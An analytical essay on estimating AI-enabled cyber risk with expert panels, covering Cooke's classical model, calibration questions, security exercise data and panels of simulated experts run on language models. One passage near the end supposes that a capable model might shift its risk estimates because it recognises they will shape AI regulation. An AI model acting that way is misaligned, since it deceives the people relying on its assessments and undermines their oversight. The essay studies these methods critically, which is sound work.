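A small panel can establish an order of magnitude if its members roughly agree. If the standard deviation of their answers is a factor of three, nine people locate the middle of expert opinion to within a factor of 2.3, and thirteen to within a factor of 1.9. Four people locate it only to within a factor of almost six, so even the order of magnitude is in doubt. Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat their results as order-of-magnitude guides, which is reasonable for the thirteen superforecasters on questions where their answers were close together, but optimistic for the four experts.

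Small panels are better at collecting reasons than at producing averages. A good argument is useful even if only one person makes it, because others can check it. If 30% of experts know of a particular obstacle to building a worm, a random panel of four has a 76% chance of including at least one of them, a panel of nine has a 96% chance, and a panel of thirteen has a 99% chance. If only 10% know of it, a panel of nine has a 39% chance of missing it.

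A few answers can also show which disagreements matter. The following table starts from the experts' 38% and replaces one of their medians at a time with the superforecasters'.

| Parameter | Experts | Superforecasters | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA5 willingness | 35% | 5% | 13% |
| TA4 willingness | 57% | 18% | 34% |
| TA4 ability to develop the exploit | 27% | 70% | 47% |
| TA4 ability to build the rest | 55% | 95% | 42% |
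| TA3 ability to develop the exploit | 1% | 25% | 38% |
| TA3 ability to build the rest | 5% | 50% | 38% |

The largest relative disagreement is a 25-fold difference over whether criminal groups can develop an elite exploit, but it changes the total by less than half a percentage point because the experts also doubt that these groups could build the rest of the worm. Replacing all three TA3 medians at once, including the one for willingness, raises the total to 45%, so it is worth changing whole classes as well as single parameters.

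TA5 willingness stands out even though the medians are unreliable. The researchers could ask the four experts which state they had in mind and whether they were assuming a war. They might learn more from the experts' reasons than from another forty answers to the same question.

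## Weighting experts by their answers to questions with known answers

When a panel splits into two camps, an analyst can ask the members questions with known answers to try to find out which of them to trust. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the main method, the classical model, in the 1980s and early 1990s. Besides the target questions, each expert answers about ten calibration questions from their own field, whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst then gives more weight to the experts who did well on these.

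### The two scores

For every question, experts give a low value, a median and a high value. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high value. The three numbers create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values across the questions.

The calibration score measures how well the actual shares match these. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula. With *N* questions, *s*ₖ as the share of true values that fell in bin *k*, and *p*ₖ as the share that should have,

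*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ)

Σ means the sum over the four bins. A perfect match gives *T* = 0. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this high through bad luck, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score of 0.01 means that such an expert would do at least this badly one time in a hundred.

An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. The analyst chooses a background range for each question, by default the smallest interval that contains everyone's answers and the truth, plus 10% at each end. If bin *k* takes up a share *r*ₖ of that range, the score for the question is

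*I* = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ)

The analyst averages this over all the questions. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the background range scores 0.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, but experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. To choose the cut-off, the analyst scores the average that each possible cut-off produces, as if it were another expert's answer, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of the two scores.

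### An example with three experts

Suppose three experts answer ten questions about percentages, with a background range of 0% to 100%. To keep the arithmetic simple, all three give 50% as the median for every question, and each expert's own range stays the same from question to question.

| Expert | Range | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
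| A | 25–75% | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.305 | 61% |
| B | 30–70% | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.173 | 34% |
| C | 45–55% | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 1.76 | 0.025 | 5% |

Expert C's ranges are much narrower than A's and have almost five times the information score, but they miss half of the true values. C's calibration score is about one-sixtieth of A's, so C gets little weight. With a cut-off of 0.05, C gets none, A gets 64% and B gets 36%.

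Suppose the target question is about the success rate of an attack, and the experts' mean estimates are 10%, 20% and 60%. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 30%, and the weights with the cut-off give about 14%.

That result depends heavily on single answers. One true value, 74%, lies between 70% and 75%, inside A's range but outside B's. If it had been 76%, A would have missed it too. With the same answers, A's calibration score would then have fallen from 0.83 to 0.31, and A's weight from 64% to 40%.

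### Tests on past panels

Researchers rarely learn the true answers to the target questions, so they test the method on the calibration questions, calculating the weights from some and checking how well the weighted panel predicts the rest. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions each. They set aside about a fifth of each panel's questions in every possible way, so a panel with ten questions was tested on all 45 possible pairs.

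Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen about one time in a thousand. On average, the product of the two scores was 1.44 times as high with performance weights, but the ratio ranged from 7.5 in a panel of five experts to less than 0.5 in a panel of eight.

The gain came entirely from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted answers had about twice the information score of the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small because calibration scores within a panel often differ by a factor of thousands. The loss matters more in a risk model whose total depends on the highest values, since ranges that are too narrow can leave out the worst outcomes.

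*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that earlier comparisons judged the method by its own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. Cross-validation avoids reusing the questions but still relies on the formula. Eggstaff and colleagues tested 62 panels, and by the method's own formula, performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of them. They also compared each weighted median with the truth. The performance-weighted median was closer than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million test predictions. These predictions reuse the answers of the same 62 panels, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

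Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights won in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found no significant difference in 40 panels. Cooke argues that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights, because it gives more weight to whoever did badly on that question. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the experts are weighted by how well they predicted all ten tosses, they count equally, and the panel gives heads a 50% chance. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance.

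Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the classical model's performance weights improved point predictions by 43%, while combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights improved them by 29%. About two-thirds of the gain was therefore available without scoring experts on calibration questions.

The method seems to work for panels as small as the worm survey's four experts. Nine of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels had four or five members. By their figures, performance weights did better in eight of these and practically tied in the ninth. Across all 33 panels, the number of experts had no clear effect on the gain.

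A panel needs at least one well-calibrated member. Performance weights raised the product of the scores by an average of 54% when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and by 14% when it was lower. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in these studies were statistically accurate. Even if a third of experts were, a randomly chosen panel of four would include no accurate expert about one time in five, and a panel of nine about one time in forty.

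In 12 of the 33 studies, the best-scoring combination gave all the weight to one expert. That person's answers may be the best available, but the result leaves out what the rest of the panel knew.

### Ten questions are a small sample

With ten questions, it is hard to tell a good expert from an overconfident one. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time has a 93% chance of missing at most two of ten true values. An expert whose ranges contain it only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of doing as well. Colson and Cooke note that removing a single question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

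The score also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose all ten questions are about ransomware in the same quarter, and the police shut down the largest group. The number of victims, the ransoms paid and the hours of lost work may all be lower than expected. An expert with sensible ranges would then miss several true values because of one surprise, and get a very low score.

Calleo studied three panels in the social sciences whose questions shared regions, periods or types of quantity. Each panel had 18 to 21 calibration questions, which gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with dependent questions, the usual score wrongly rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%. Adding more questions of the same kind eventually stops helping. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited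 number gives no more information than about 15 independent ones.

The analyst also has to assume that people who do well on the calibration questions will do well on the target questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends calibration questions from the same field as the target, preferably predictions rather than questions about the past. The calibration questions in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) closely matched the target, because the experts estimated past changes in food prices before forecasting future ones. Questions about a worm that causes $10 billion in damage have no such match. Someone may know how quickly companies install patches and still be wrong about whether a state would release a worm.

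Some evidence suggests that the scores measure knowledge of the subject. In an experiment by Cooke and Goossens, teachers at a technical training institution scored better than their students on calibration and information when answering technical questions. But in the study by McKenzie and colleagues, IT professionals were hardly better calibrated than students even on questions about their own industry, so an analyst can't assume that experts will score well.

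### What security experts expected and what attackers achieved

A cyber defence exercise in the Baltic region allowed a rare comparison between experts' estimates and real attempts to break in. Before the exercise, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012), in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, asked 15 participants how likely an attacker was to run their own code on a defender's machine under each of eight combinations of conditions. Sixteen attackers then tried to break into the defenders' networks.

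The researchers could check only one of the eight combinations. For that one, a model based on the experts' answers predicted an 80% success rate, but only 56 of 169 attempts (33%) succeeded. The rate for individual machines ranged from 6% to 78%, so conditions that the survey left out must have mattered a great deal.

Holm and colleagues recommend weighting experts by a method such as Cooke's, which they did not have enough data to use. But weighting cannot correct the error when every expert's estimate is too high. The experts' answers for this combination ranged from 50% to 99%, so any weighted average would have been at least 50%, well above the observed 33%.

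The experts may also have interpreted the question differently from the researchers. The researchers counted each run of an exploit as an attack, while some experts may have counted several tries as one attack. If each try independently succeeds 33% of the time, four tries give an 80% chance of at least one success, the same figure the experts predicted. A clearer definition of an attack might have improved the estimate more than any weighting.

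Weighting by reputation would not have helped much either. The most accurate respondent had 13 years of professional experience and rated their own expertise 3 out of 5, and many others had more experience or a higher rating. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2013) examined what correlates with calibration in four cybersecurity surveys with 271 respondents. Calibration did not correlate significantly with experience or self-rated expertise, but it had a correlation of 0.41 with how closely a person agreed with the others.

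When researchers have no calibration questions, they can instead weight experts by how closely they agree with the group, but this is a weak substitute. In the Baltic exercise, the average answer for the tested combination was 81%, while the most accurate expert said 50%. Weighting by consensus would have given that expert less influence.

Other security studies from about the same time did use Cooke's method. Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt used it to estimate how long a professional tester needs to find an unknown flaw in software. They considered 16 kinds of project, which differed in the security measures the developers had taken. According to the weighted estimates, two weeks were enough for a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw in any of the 16 kinds. For some kinds, one working week gave a 95% chance.

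The same three researchers applied the method to 24 attack scenarios, 16 on servers and eight on users' own machines, in *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*. For *Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (2012), Ryan, Mazzuchi, Cooke and others asked security experts both calibration and target questions in structured interviews. They used the answers to set probability distributions for the parameters of cyberattack models. SaferAI uses its panels for the same purpose.

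In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) later used ready-made exploits, without adapting them to the target, in 1,223 attacks on servers. Only eight attacks succeeded (0.7%), all using the same exploit. The specialists in the Baltic exercise had succeeded about 50 times as often. The conditions differed in other ways too, but success rates depend so much on the attacker that a question about the success rate of remote attacks is too vague unless it says who is attacking and with what tools.

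### Calibration questions for AI and cyber risk

The recent AI-cyber panels gave every member equal weight, and SaferAI checked its experts' answers only against one another's, not against known facts.

Adding calibration questions would have taken little extra work. Ten questions with three numbers each make 30 numbers, while the ransomware panel's members each gave 400 over two rounds. The harder part is finding good questions. The panel's members answered in their own time, so they could have looked up any published figure. Researchers would need results that are still unpublished, or events that will happen within a few weeks. Some possible questions are:

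| Question | What it helps to test | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| How many victims will ransomware groups name on their websites next month? | Estimates of the number of attacks | Victims who pay quickly may not appear |
| What share of affected machines will still lack a given patch after 30 days? | Estimates of the chance of getting in | Scans miss machines inside company networks |
| What share of attempts will succeed in a coming defence exercise? | Estimates of the chance of success | Exercise networks differ from real ones |
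| What did a new AI model score in an unpublished hacking test? | Knowledge of what AI can do | The score depends on how the test was run |

For the last of these, the question would have to describe the test closely. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues drew on complained that test results are hard to compare because developers have no standard way of reporting them. They welcomed more realistic tests, such as those the UK's AI Security Institute runs on cyber ranges (simulated networks). Unpublished results from these tests would be more useful than another score on competition exercises.

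Mixing such questions would also reduce the risk that one surprise affects all the answers. But none of them tests whether an expert can judge how much AI *changes* an attacker's chance of success. To test that, researchers could ask experts to predict the success rates with and without AI in uplift studies that have finished but not yet been published. A panel might also need separate weights for the baseline and the uplift, since superforecasters did better on the baseline and virologists did better on the uplift in the laboratory trial on biological risk.

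### Comparison with a tournament record

Colson and Cooke point out that choosing superforecasters was already a strict form of performance weighting, since it gave everyone else in the Good Judgment Project a weight of zero.

A long record shows much more reliably than ten questions whether someone's probabilities can be trusted. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has about a 1% chance of missing fewer than 20 of 100 true values, while a perfectly calibrated expert will almost always miss fewer than 20. But most questions in a tournament record were about other subjects, and the record shows how well people judge yes-or-no events, which is a different task from giving a range for the number of attacks or the size of a ransom.

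The superforecasters' tournament record is more relevant to whether a state would release a worm than to whether a criminal group can write an elite exploit. The tournaments included questions about what governments would do, but the exploit question is technical, and a good political forecaster has no obvious advantage on it. The record is therefore a reason to give extra weight to the superforecasters' estimate of 5% for the willingness of the most capable states, against the experts' 35%. It is a weaker reason to prefer their estimates of what criminal groups can do.

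Neither kind of record gives much evidence of how well someone estimates very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of 100 independent events whose true chance is 1%. The chance that none of them happens is 37%, and the forecaster would then look right despite being wrong by a factor of ten.

Researchers could also ask both groups the same calibration questions. If thirteen superforecasters and four experts all answered the same ten questions about recent attacks and patching, their scores would be on a common scale. Researchers could then weight each person by their answers instead of by the group they were recruited for.

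## Panels simulated with language models

Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's two-hour Cybench workshop with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in place of the experts. The simulation took five minutes and cost $1.69. SaferAI used simulated experts for all nine of its attack models because a human panel had taken weeks or months to do just one.

### How a simulated panel works

The researcher first writes a persona for each simulated expert, a short profile that goes into the language model's instructions. Lorenz and Fritz used five: a defensive security specialist, an engineer who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. SaferAI had another language model draft its profiles, which add a character trait and a way of working. One profile describes a tester who breaks into large companies' networks with permission, values stealth and thinks about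 what works in practice.

Every simulated expert receives the same evidence, such as the attack scenario, the baseline and a description of a hacking exercise, and returns an estimate with written reasons. In Lorenz and Fritz's version, another copy of the model acts as mediator, as a facilitator does in a human Delphi study. The experts revise their estimates once, and the panel's answer is the mean of the revised estimates. SaferAI uses a single round because a second one made little difference in early trials.

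Simulated panels allow some checks that human panels don't. A researcher can put each question to a fresh copy of the model, whereas people remember the answers they have just given. The researcher can also change the evidence and run the panel again. Lorenz and Fritz did this with a 2019 study in which experts had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. When they added a few years of newer measurements, the GPT-5.1 panel's median estimates fell by about 20%, even for the year 2300, though Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that this was the right amount.

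### Predicting benchmark scores

Nobody knows the true chance that a criminal group succeeds with AI's help, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their simulated panels on numbers they could check, which were AI systems' scores on the cybersecurity benchmarks Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. They removed one score, gave the panel the others with descriptions of the AI systems, and asked it to predict the missing one. In the February 2026 version of their paper, the correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, depending on the benchmark and on whether the panel ran on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1.

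The predictions also improved with more evidence. On Cybench, the correlation was near zero or negative when the panel was given only anonymous numbers, and above 0.85 when it was given all the descriptions. On BountyBench, it was about 0.82 with the numbers alone. BountyBench has separate scores for finding, exploiting and patching flaws, so a missing score can be predicted well from the others in the table.

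When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench scores from memory, GPT-5.1 was wrong by 18.9 percentage points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4. Both were wrong by less than 5 points when given the other scores, which suggests that their accuracy did not come mainly from having seen the scores in training.

On Cybench, most of the improvement came from knowing which AI system the score belonged to. One simulated expert put GPT-4o at about 30% because it was probably weaker than Claude Opus 4 (38%) and clearly stronger than o3-mini (22.5%). This is good reasoning, but it relies on knowing how AI products compare, which people write about constantly. Estimating how many criminals would start using ransomware requires different knowledge, and there is no table of similar cases with known numbers to compare against.

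Lorenz and Fritz accept that benchmark scores cannot validate estimates about attackers. They reasonably treat the test as necessary but not sufficient for showing that an estimator is reliable. But the test is least informative about the parameters that depend on criminals' behaviour. SaferAI's human experts also disagreed most about these parameters.

### The gap between two human groups

Lorenz and Fritz compared their simulated panels with human experts on the Cybench workshop's question about the chance that a criminal group creates and deploys malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points.

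These human panels were Groups A and B of the same SaferAI workshop. According to the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published, Group A had four people for the two easiest exercises and three for the rest, and Group B had one fewer person each time. From the easiest exercise to the hardest, the groups' final averages differed by about 1, 14, 9, 25 and 34 points, or 16.6 points on average.

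The two groups had the same materials and a similar mix of people, yet the gap between their estimates was as large as the effect they were estimating. Across the five exercises, the experts as a whole put the chance of success an average of 16 percentage points above the 25% baseline. Discussion within the groups does not explain much of the gap, because it was already about 16 points in the answers people gave before discussing each exercise, excluding one person who had probably misunderstood the first exercise.

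Repeating a panel this small could therefore give a very different answer. Even two panels of seven would differ by about 10 points on average if the experts' errors were independent. This estimate is rough because the same few people answered all five questions, so the workshop provides only one comparison between groups.

GPT-5.1's 5.0-point difference from Group A is weaker evidence for the simulated panel than it seems. A model that close to Group A must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B. Group A's five averages are also easy to match because they mostly rise with difficulty. A rule that starts at 30% and adds 10 points for each harder exercise misses them by only 3.5 points on average, though it was chosen with the averages already known.

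SaferAI had compared its own simulated experts with the same two groups, and they closely matched one, apparently Group B, since Murray and colleagues say the match was with the more conservative experts. So one simulated panel agreed with the more worried group and another with the more sceptical group. The researchers counted both results as encouraging, although most plausible answers will be close to some expert's estimate when human experts are this divided.

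### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI ran five expert personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate the probabilities and quantities in its nine attack models, which range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by states. It could compare the simulated experts with people on only one attack model, a ransomware attack that nine human experts had also assessed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the size of the ransom, were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

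The two panels' probabilities matched partly because both panels started from the same baselines, most of which left little room for increases. Small differences also compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated experts' estimates were 6% lower for all six probabilities, the resulting chance of a successful attack would be 31% lower. If two quantities are each 70% lower, the total damage is lower by a factor of 11. In SaferAI's simulation, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in damage than the simulated experts' did, in some cases more than ten times larger, and the difference grew with AI ability.

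The simulated experts also agreed more with one another than the humans did. As AI became more capable, the humans' estimates of total damage became more spread out at the high end, which makes sense for AI systems that nobody had seen yet. The simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder exercise, although their instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too.

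The simulated experts' narrow ranges may have distorted the results. In two of the nine attack models, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts' stated reason was that unreliable AI tools would hinder attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that these experts had often replaced lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowers the mean.

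For example, a PERT curve with a most likely value of 10 attacks a year and a range of 5 to 105 has a mean of 25. If this is the baseline and a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely value to 12, with a range of 8 to 16, the new mean is 12. The risk model roughly halves the number of attacks, although the expert expected AI to increase it.

Murray and colleagues had a human expert check all the simulated estimates for implausible values. They acknowledge that the resulting totals may be systematically too low and that their personas may have been too similar to produce real disagreement.

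### A question with two readings

In a later version of their paper, Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware panel with GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, and found that one of its questions was ambiguous. According to the briefing sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was about the average ransom, which the human experts took to mean the average among victims who pay. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel included the victims who pay nothing, so they started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all the estimates for the least capable AI were within 6% of $550,000.

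SaferAI's simulated experts may have made the same mistake, since $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000, and 70% was the largest gap SaferAI reported. If so, part of the difference between its human and simulated experts was unrelated to AI.

The second round made the problem worse in the Opus 4.1 panel. One persona had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, it lowered its answer to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. The corresponding persona in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others had included the chance of payment in theirs. Both models' personas referred to the panel's average or feedback in nearly all their second-round explanations, whereas the human experts almost never did.

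Opus 4.1's written explanations gave no sign of the misreading. They mentioned only things like "modest increases", and the $165,000 appeared only in the reasoning that the model produced before its answer. Lorenz and Fritz also sorted 1,862 human and simulated explanations by the kinds of reasons they contained. These reasons explained only another 1.8% of the variation in the estimates beyond what the question and the panel already explained.

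### Five personas, one model

The choice of persona made little difference. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists with five identical superforecasters, the estimates for the Cybench question changed by an average of 3.0 percentage points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Opus 4.1. Switching models changed the estimates by at least 7.8 points, because GPT-5.1's estimates were 5.0 points from Group A's and Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points away.

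Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the Delphi procedure matters more than the personas. But SaferAI found that a second round hardly changed its results, so the answers probably depend mostly on the underlying model.

The models differed much more on quantities. These are the median final estimates for the ransomware attack if AI can solve the hardest exercise:

| Quantity | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
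|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 4 times the baseline number of attempts for GPT-5.1, 6 times for the human experts and 79 times for Opus 4.1. Yet both models' personas listed the same obstacles, such as police action and a crowded market. Running GPT-5.1 a hundred times would have estimated its answer precisely, but would not have shown that Opus 4.1's answer was almost 20 times as high.

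Fortuna and Bertalanič's correlations suggest that the extra personas add little. If the errors of five personas are as correlated as those of repeated answers from one model, the five are equivalent to about 1.1 independent respondents. One answer from each of five different models is equivalent to about 1.5. Personas may vary more than repeated answers do, but the superforecaster test suggests that the difference is small.

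There is no standard correction for simulated experts, because their errors do not all go in the same direction. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with senior security professionals on 18 questions about risk scenarios, and the models' ratings were mostly lower. SaferAI's simulated experts also gave lower estimates than its human experts, but Opus 4.1's estimates of the number of attackers and attempts were far higher.

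### Language models as forecasters

Language models have a better record on questions whose answers eventually become known. In the research Lorenz and Fritz review, models forecast poorly compared with human experts in 2022. By 2024, systems that looked up information before answering were approaching the accuracy of human crowds, and the combined forecasts of several models were statistically indistinguishable from a crowd's. An ordinary crowd is a lower standard than a group of superforecasters, but AI has improved a great deal since 2024.

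Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of people and AI systems, has not yet covered the technical questions most relevant to AI risk. Even if a language model matched superforecasters on elections and wars, it would therefore be unclear how well it forecasts technical questions, as it is for superforecasters.

### When simulated experts are useful

Lorenz and Fritz present simulated panels as an addition to human ones. People would estimate the most important parameters, and language models would fill in the less important ones or update an old human study as conditions change. Murray and colleagues argue that language models only need to match human forecasters to be useful, because they are much faster and cheaper and would let researchers collect far more estimates. But more estimates help little if they share the same error, and showing that a model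 matches human experts is hard when two groups of experts differ by 16.6 points.

Jackson and colleagues' 2026 report describes a workshop whose participants had mixed views on simulating experts with language models. Some were concerned that the method is new and lacks evidence, but there was also strong interest in testing it, because few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues want simulated experts to follow a structured process, with human experts overseeing them. They cite research in which language models' estimates varied from one model to another and were biased towards well-documented situations. This bias is a particular problem for new kinds of attack, about which little has been written.

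They also worry about using AI to judge the risks of AI. A more capable model might change its answers because it recognises that they will affect how people regulate AI. Even accurate estimates might not persuade policymakers, who are used to relying on human experts.

Simulated panels are already good enough for testing a questionnaire. Lorenz and Fritz's two reruns of the ransomware panel cost $87 in total. If SaferAI had simulated the panel first, it could have found the ambiguous ransom question before nine experts spent weeks on their answers.
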